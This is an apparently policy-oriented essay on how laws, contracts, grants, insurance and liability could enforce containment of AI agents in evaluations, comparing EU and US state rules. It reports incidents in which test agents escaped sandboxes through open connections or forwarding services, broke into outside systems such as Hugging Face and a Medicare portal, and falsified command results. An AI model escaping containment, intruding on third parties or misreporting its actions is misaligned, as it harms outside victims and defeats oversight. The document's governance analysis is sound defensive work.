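Every outside evaluator described so far got into an AI company because the company agreed to it. A law can take that choice away, but only if somebody can enforce the law. That requires:

- a named party that has to comply
- a standard definite enough to fail
- evidence that the party has to produce
- a verifier with access to the evidence
- a penalty
- a starting date

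A rule that "developers should contain their agents responsibly" meets only the first condition. None of the laws below is as strict as a rule that would meet all six, such as one requiring every company training a frontier model, starting next January, to prove to a state inspector each quarter that its test agents couldn't contact outside computers, with a $1 million fine for failure.

### The European Union

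The EU's AI Act of 2024 carries the largest fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to companies whose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, provide cybersecurity for the models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

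These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request access to source code. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

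Two exclusions in Article 2 exempt much research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The university's protein agent could qualify if the university built it only for research. The commercial model it runs on would not, because the supplier sells it for many other purposes.

The Act's other exclusion matters more for AI companies. It covers research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI had not released the research model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so tests of that model probably fell outside the Act. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to exclude because OpenAI had already released it.

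This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent's escape from a simulated test doesn't fit that definition well.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. This helps with models that reach the market, but does little about a model that a company builds, tests and never sells. An explanatory passage in the Act also suggests that the duties shouldn't apply to a model that a company develops and uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

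The Act doesn't specify how to contain an agent. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and its chapter on safety and security helps companies demonstrate that they comply with Article 55. A company that doesn't sign the code has to demonstrate compliance some other way. The code's security measures include sandboxes, mainly to keep a model's weights from leaving the company. A sandbox that keeps the weights in could still let an agent attack Hugging Face.

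OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the EU code and California law. The framework states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." The containers of July 2026 arguably fit that description, because they had no direct internet access. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control risk tiers as exploratory, so an inspector would struggle to show that the company had breached them.

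### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share much of their wording. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so the laws could influence how companies behave nationwide. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and SB 315's main duties begin in January 2028.

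*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), *S. 8828* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Outside testers such as AISI, Irregular and a university that rents a model don't train models of that size, so they have no duties under these laws, even when they run a dangerous model with its safeguards off. New York also expressly exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

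The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments to the state, normally every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

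"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A company could judge correctly that a hacking test posed no such risk and still let an agent break into a small business.

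None of these laws requires a sandbox. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to matters such as cybersecurity, incidents and internal use, and New York requires the description to be "in detail". Because the developer writes the framework, it sets its own standard, and a vague commitment is easy to meet. The developer can also weaken a commitment later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

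According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version of the act required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act has neither requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

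She had a point, because it is hard to test whether a safeguard is "appropriate". But the amendments removed the duty instead of making it specific. New York's Department of Financial Services may still be able to add some detail, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking power as broad.

The penalties are small for companies of this size, since one with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and BillTrack50 (2025) puts California's maximum at $1 million.

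### Who checks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mostly on what developers report. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but neither law requires it to hire any. New York is creating an office to carry out its law, and large developers will pay the costs.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they follow their frameworks and meet related duties. The auditor must have access to all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. In the report, the auditor must assess internal controls in detail, explain any material failures to comply, and disclose the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

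Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. That is the right aim, but several gaps in the law could prevent it from being met.

The mandatory audit covers the section on frameworks and transparency, but not the separate section on reporting incidents to the state. An auditor would check whether a company followed its own incident procedure, but not necessarily whether it reported incidents to Illinois.

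On access, the law refers to "materials" and doesn't mention staff interviews or tests on live systems. An auditor who read only the documents for Irregular's tests would have concluded that the tests were offline. But the duty to assess internal controls in detail gives an auditor a good argument for testing the connection, and auditors should insist on doing so. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises.

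**Independence.** The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The law doesn't define "financial interest". The rule clearly seems to exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether the rule excludes a consulting firm, such as Accenture, that earns money by helping businesses use the developer's models.

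Illinois' emergency agency and attorney general receive the redacted report. They can request access to the auditor's report, but the law lets the developer redact that too, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security.

The law also protects some whistleblowers, who may know things that aren't in any document. Developers can't punish employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them every month. A researcher who merely noticed agents leaving each other notes might not be covered, though the state's general whistleblower law could still apply.

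On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate as experts in assessing AI risks. This framework is voluntary, according to a press release from the California State Senate. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

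An early version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The summary of the final law does not include this presumption. Dropping it weakened the incentive to volunteer, but also removed the risk that lenient certification would protect a careless company.

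The two laws may help Illinois more than they constrain anyone in California. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI. California's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and it has until January 2028 to act on the designation of verification organizations.

| Law | Who must comply | Does it reach agents used only internally? | Does it demand containment? | Who checks | Largest fine | Start |
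|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for systemic risk | partly; it excludes research and testing before release | no specific rule; the voluntary code lists sandboxes | the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | mainly large frontier developers | yes, for catastrophic risk | only what the developer's framework promises | the state, mostly from developers' reports | $1 million | January 2026 |
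| New York RAISE Act | mainly large frontier developers | yes, for catastrophic risk | only what the developer's framework promises | a new state office, mostly from developers' reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | mainly large frontier developers | yes, for catastrophic risk | only what the developer's framework promises | an independent auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million | audits from January 2028 |
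| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | organisations that audit AI | only if the developer volunteers | no | the state oversees the auditors | — | SB 813 in January 2027, with agency duties due by January 2028 |

### The Medicare case and incident reporting

An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Whether such laws would have prevented the delay depends more on how they define an incident than on the deadlines they set.

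The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It has to be one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk

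Unauthorised access to a health insurance portal isn't on the list. The case would probably count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes.

The breach of Hugging Face comes closer. It isn't known to have killed or injured anyone, but METR found that some of the agents had falsified the results of commands. The last item excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI couldn't easily rely on that exception, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. A regulator would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

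| Rule | Deadline | Status on 18 June 2026 | Would it have covered the Medicare case? | Who would have received the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | in force | probably not | California |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | not yet in force | probably not | New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | not yet signed | probably not | Illinois |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | duties in force, but no fines yet | doubtful | the EU's AI Office |

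An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered the incident. National Law Review reports that this version's list of safety incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and unauthorised use of a model. If the act had kept that wording and been in force, New York might have received an early report. The amended act adopted California's narrower definition.

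The reporting periods also start when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. If OpenAI had recognised a reportable incident on 18 June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 21 June, and California's rule would have required one by 3 July. If it had found out only on 8 September, a report two days later would have met both deadlines. A company that doesn't look for incidents can therefore delay its duty to report them. New York and Illinois limit this slightly by starting the period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

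None of these laws specifically requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. The three states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that doesn't cover a quiet intrusion that poses no such risk. Ordinary data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

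The October practices from the three US agencies call for operators to notify affected parties, but they are voluntary. A law could require a developer to notify the owner of any outside system within 72 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered it without permission. The requirement shouldn't depend on death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, because the owner needs the warning to find out how serious the breach is.

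### Promises that companies can change

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord, which nobody can enforce in court. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they committed to independent external auditors. The Associated Press reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

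Companies' own safety frameworks are often more detailed than the accord. They can become partly enforceable, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law. But a company can put its more ambitious promises in a different document. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 probably doesn't require OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, though it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

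Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its framework's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is understandable for a single company, since its pause might only help a less careful rival. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, and the pledge no longer applies then. A legal duty on all of them would remove much of that problem.

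The main arguments for voluntary rules are that companies can change their practices much faster than legislatures can change laws, and that companies have most of the expertise. OpenAI announced wider live monitoring and a rule for pausing runs within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, while the first audits under Illinois' law can't be due before 2028. If a legislature had required virtual machines in 2025, it would have been enforcing a safeguard that OpenAI's agents could escape in 2026.

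The criteria that laws use to identify dangerous models can also become outdated. For instance, the threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently. To try to prevent this, California has its Department of Technology review the main definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

**The case against.** OpenAI's fast response came after its agents had broken into another company. Before the breach, it had been free to decide that an alert from its monitoring tool didn't justify stopping a run. Voluntary rules also bind only the companies that accept them, and those companies usually decide what counts as success. Developers' expertise is a reason to let them choose their methods, but not to let them decide whether to tell a victim or show an auditor the logs.

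A sensible division would leave sandbox design to developers and have the law set requirements for results, evidence and notice. The state laws partly do this by requiring reports and, in Illinois, audits, but they still let each developer define most of the results an auditor will check.

### Federal orders and the FTC inquiry

The federal government has so far relied mainly on cooperation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring some developers to share safety-test results with the government. PPC Land reports that on 2 June 2026 he signed a new order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. A review before release would also miss harm during training and internal tests.

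The White House has also proposed a national policy framework for AI. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from July, and a proposal creates no duties for developers. Congress could eventually replace the state laws with a federal one. That would help if the new law included audits and a wider definition of an incident, but it could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

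California, New York and Illinois can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of certain state requirements. Once a developer declares that it will follow the document, failing to do so violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on that developer. The guidance would need reporting standards about as strict as the state's, and Illinois would also require it to include independent audits.

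Even without such a designation, National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court could then consider them in a lawsuit, although they aren't law.

The most direct federal pressure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

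The FTC can demand documents and testimony, which gives it access that a voluntary evaluator may lack. It has no general power to set standards for sandboxes, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that its agents couldn't reach the internet when they could, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive. It would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead customers about something important to them, which is harder if the statement appeared only in a prompt or a contract with a testing firm.

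The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company violates it. Such orders have often required regular outside assessments of a company's privacy or security. An order against an AI developer could require audits of its test environments, but only after the FTC had investigated and either reached a settlement or won its case.

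## Binding evaluators, universities and suppliers

The state laws on frontier AI place duties on companies that train very large models. They do not cover testing firms and universities that borrow or rent such a model, small companies that build products on someone else's model, cloud providers that only supply the computers, or automated laboratories that run experiments an agent orders.

Official guidance is meant for a wider range of organisations. The Australian government, for example, lists small and medium businesses among the intended readers of *Securing AI testing environments*, but nobody has to follow it. Anyone who controls something these organisations need, such as a model, a grant or an insurance policy, can make such guidance binding by requiring them to follow it as a condition of access.

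| Lever | Who can use it | Status for containing agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for model access | developer | in use |
| Research grant | funder | proposal; in use for biosafety |
| Government purchase | agency | proposal; in use for data security |
| Cloud or laboratory terms | provider | general bans on misuse in use; special rules for agents are a proposal |
| Insurance | insurer | in use for ordinary cyber risks, rare for agents |
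| Liability | courts | existing law applies but is largely untested |
| Journal requirement | editors | proposal; in use for clinical trials |

### Contracts for model access

A developer can withhold access to a model until the tester accepts its conditions. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the environment. The tester checks this before every evaluation. Before the runs, the tester also has the model try to find a way out of the environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirms that each task can be solved. During the runs, a monitor given the permitted scope stops any run that goes outside it.

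These terms directly address the failures in Irregular's environments. But Anthropic hasn't said how it verifies that testers comply, and the published terms don't settle who tells an outside victim or who pays for the damage.

The security standard for payment cards has worked in a similar way since 2004. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks make banks responsible for the merchants they serve, and a merchant that ignores the standard risks being fined or barred from taking cards. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire.

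The results have been mixed. Verizon, which sold such assessments, reported that 55% of the organisations it checked in 2016 met the whole standard, but only 28% did in 2019. The retailer Target said it had passed its assessment in September 2013, but by mid-December thieves had taken about 40 million customers' card numbers. The threat of losing access can get many businesses to adopt a standard, but a yearly check doesn't ensure that they keep meeting it. That is a good reason to test an agent's environment before every evaluation.

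The main weakness of access contracts is that a developer can also withhold a model to punish criticism. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and face a "lopsided power dynamic" with developers. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He is right, and a contract can only reduce the problem. It could guarantee access to the developer's next two models whatever the evaluator finds, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access to later ones.

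### What NIST's workshop found about suppliers

Many agents depend on a chain of suppliers. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said model providers, resellers, cloud providers and other companies may control the technical records and the means of fixing a fault. How an organisation buys AI can also limit what it learns during an incident. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification, commitments to keep evidence, and clear lines of communication along the chain.

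Suppose a university rents its model through a reseller, and the cloud company behind the reseller deletes its logs after 30 days. The university's agent deletes a project's data, and the university discovers this 40 days later. Its contract with the reseller doesn't help if the reseller never obtained any right to the cloud company's logs. Each supplier therefore has to bind the next one to the same duties.

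Keeping all records could expose patient data or unpublished research. MeriTalk reports that participants recognised this tension between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive information. Storing encrypted copies that only a named investigator can open after an incident could ease the tension.

These findings summarise what participants said and are not binding. NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, and MeriTalk notes that the agency has set no deadlines.

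### A model contract

A contract between a developer and an outside evaluator could answer the main questions as follows. The deadlines are examples.

| Question | Clause | Failure in 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies that the environment is disconnected? | The evaluator, before every evaluation and after every change. The developer's system issues no key to the model without a passing test. | Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was offline |
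| What test proves it? | From inside the sandbox, the evaluator tries to reach a server the developer controls, directly and through every permitted service. Nothing may arrive. | open internet at Irregular, forwarding by OpenAI's internal services |
| What may the agent attack? | Only listed targets, with limits phrased as orders. Fictional companies use web addresses reserved for testing. | fictional targets that shared a name with real websites |
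| Can the agent finish? | The evaluator solves each task in the same sandbox first. | agents that looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their target |
| Who watches live? | A named person at the evaluator. The developer also receives severe alerts. Runs stop if the monitor fails. | three days without live monitoring at AISI |
| Who can stop a run? | Either party alone, within ten minutes. Restarting takes both. | the OpenAI run that continued after the alert of 27 June |
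| Who notifies outsiders? | The evaluator, within 24 hours of learning of a break-in. If it hasn't, the developer does so within 48. | victims who heard from nobody for weeks or months |
| What records remain? | Each run's configuration and test result, for two years. If a fault appears later, the evaluator tells every client which runs it affected. | the January incident that Anthropic found in August |
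| Who pays? | The evaluator for faults in its environment, the developer for ignored alerts or withheld information. A victim can claim the full amount from either. | damage for which each company could blame the other |

The most useful of these clauses is the one that links the key to the test. An evaluator who forgets to run the test gets no key, and the model doesn't respond without one. In Irregular's environments, the test's attempt to connect would have reached the developer's server, so the developer would not have issued a key. A dishonest evaluator could run the test on one machine and the evaluation on another, so the developer should sometimes watch.

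AISI would have needed an exception to the connection test, because it wanted its agents to have internet access. The clauses on live monitoring and stopping would have mattered most in its case. OpenAI ran the July evaluation in its own environment, so no contract with an evaluator would have covered that evaluation.

Web addresses ending in ".test" can never belong to a real company, because internet standards reserve that ending. Using them makes an exercise slightly less realistic but removes a cause of two of the incidents.

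A contract between a developer and an evaluator also can't authorise an agent to break into the computers of a third party that hasn't agreed to it. Human security testers ran into a similar problem in 2019, when Iowa's court administration hired two of them to break into a courthouse. The county owned the building and didn't know about the arrangement, so its officers arrested the testers. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

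The 24-hour deadline would have saved only about two days in Anthropic's first three incidents, because Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. The earliest dated from April, and most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking for incidents. The clause on records is therefore more valuable than the one on notification.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues for that clause. It points out that security testing contracts usually define targets, exclusions and stop conditions, but assume the environment works as both parties think. It proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" that lets a client find out later whether a faulty configuration affected its runs.

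The Irregular incidents show why outsiders need a record of each run's configuration. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Both accounts could be true if the scenarios shared a set-up, but outsiders can't tell without that record.

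A developer could use the stopping clause to interrupt a test that was going badly for it. The contract should therefore give the evaluator back the time it lost and let it publish the number of interruptions and the reasons given.

The payment clause is the hardest to agree on. A non-profit with 20 employees can't compensate several large companies, and unlimited liability would probably drive it out of this work. The contract could cap the evaluator's share at the amount of its insurance and have the developer cover the rest. A cap weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful only slightly, because a small organisation can't pay more than it has. The developer should also pay the evaluation fee regardless of the findings.

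### Grants and government purchases

A research funder can bind universities that no AI law covers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had biosafety rules for research with engineered genetic material since 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for this research must follow the rules in all such research it does, whoever pays for it, and can lose funding if it doesn't.

The rules made biosafety committees routine, but for years researchers widely ignored the requirement to report serious adverse events. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, NIH asked for reports from trials that used the same type of virus. Researchers sent in 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 on time. A funder could make connection tests and incident reports a condition of grants for work with agents, but it would have to inspect some of the records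 itself.

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker notes that the US government often uses its purchasing power to enforce policies, and draws lessons for AI from the government's cybersecurity rules.

Those rules show how voluntary guidance can become binding. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* explains that NIST's enhanced controls for sensitive information don't automatically apply to contractors, but agencies have written some of them into contracts and grants. The highest level of the US defence department's certification programme requires 24 of them. An agency could also write the October practices into a contract or grant that pays a university or testing firm to run agents.

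Such conditions have been enforceable against universities. In 2025 a research corporation affiliated with Georgia Tech paid $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle claims that a laboratory with defence contracts had failed to run antivirus software and that the university had submitted a false security score. The government learned of the problem from two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, who brought the case.

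Procurement rules change slowly. NIST revised its enhanced controls in May 2026 and added 80, but the defence programme still used the February 2021 version and needed further rulemaking to adopt the new one. A five-year-old rule for confining agents would predate nearly all of today's agents.

The scope of these rules also suits data better than agents. National Law Review's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes a five-phase process, with approvals along the way, for contractors that hold sensitive federal information. The process covers only components that handle that information or protect components that do. A package service that hosts public software might fall outside that scope, even though an agent could use it to escape its sandbox. Conditions for agents should cover everything the agent can reach.

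### Cloud and laboratory terms

A cloud provider can suspend a customer quickly, and the large providers already forbid attacks on other people's systems. Amazon publishes rules on which security tests customers may run on their own cloud systems. A provider could also require anyone who tests an agent's hacking skill to block outgoing traffic by default.

Providers usually can't see what task an agent has been given, so an authorised exercise may look much like a real attack. They therefore rely heavily on complaints, which arrive after the harm. Strict terms may also drive customers to a competitor with looser ones.

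Automated laboratories could require customers to disclose that an agent designed an experiment and to name the scientist responsible for it. The closest precedent is the screening of DNA orders, which a group of suppliers agreed on in 2009, but voluntary terms can be uneven. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A laboratory's terms protect the public only if it and its competitors apply them well.

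### Insurance and liability

An insurer can charge more or refuse cover until a client takes precautions. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in. They often relied on the client's word that it was in place. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a manufacturer's policy because the manufacturer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

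Cancelling a policy punishes the client but may leave an outside victim with nobody able to pay. An insurer of agent tests should ask for the results of connection tests and drills before it sells the policy. It would still struggle to set a price, because few incidents have produced known losses. Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

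Liability could reach any operator, whatever its size. In 1988, for example, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to spread unnoticed, but it disabled computers across the internet. A court convicted him even though he hadn't intended the damage, because he had intended to enter the computers without permission. He received probation and a fine of about $10,000. The appeal court put the cost of dealing with the program at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

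An AI agent may break into a system without anyone intending it. The victim would then usually have to prove that the operator was careless and that this caused the loss, even though the operator holds most of the evidence. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

A stricter rule would make the operator pay for damage however careful it had been, as US law commonly does for blasting. I think this is fair for hacking tests with reduced safeguards, because the operator chose to run the test and the victim had no say. It would be excessive for a student's data-analysis agent. Even for hacking tests, it could discourage small groups from useful work unless they can get insurance.

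Victims would also benefit from an independent account of what happened. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory powers.

### Journal requirements

Journals can refuse to publish research that doesn't meet their conditions. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to require researchers to register clinical trials in advance. The number of trials on the main US register rose by 73% in five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. But a later study of 323 trials published in 2008 found that fewer than half were adequately registered, and that almost a third of the adequately registered trials reported different main outcomes from the ones registered.

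A journal could require authors who used an agent to submit its transcripts, the number of analyses it ran, and the result of a connection test. The rule would work only if reviewers read some of this material. It would come too late to prevent an escape, and would have little effect on companies that publish results on their own websites.

### The cost to small groups

All these conditions would be hardest on small groups. A connection test takes seconds, but keeping someone on duty at all times is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. At $120,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year, far more than a research group of three could afford.

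Most such groups don't need it, because an agent that analyses public data in a container without network access is in the lowest risk level. Groups that do more dangerous work could share a certified environment. If 40 groups shared the cost of the five people, each would pay $15,000 a year. Similarly, the payment-card standard sets far fewer requirements for a shop that leaves card numbers entirely to a certified payment company.

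From 2004 the DETER testbed, a shared facility based at the University of Southern California, let security researchers run risky experiments, including with malicious software, on isolated computers. The US National Science Foundation is funding a successor called SPHERE. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST testbed programme, launched in July 2026, that evaluates models on data kept from their developers. That programme measures performance and doesn't appear to give researchers a secure place to run agents. A certified public environment for containing advanced agents therefore seems to be only a proposal.

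Sharing also spreads mistakes. One wrong setting could expose all 40 groups at once, much as faults in Irregular's environments affected four developers. Each group should therefore run its own connection test before every evaluation, even if someone else has certified the environment.
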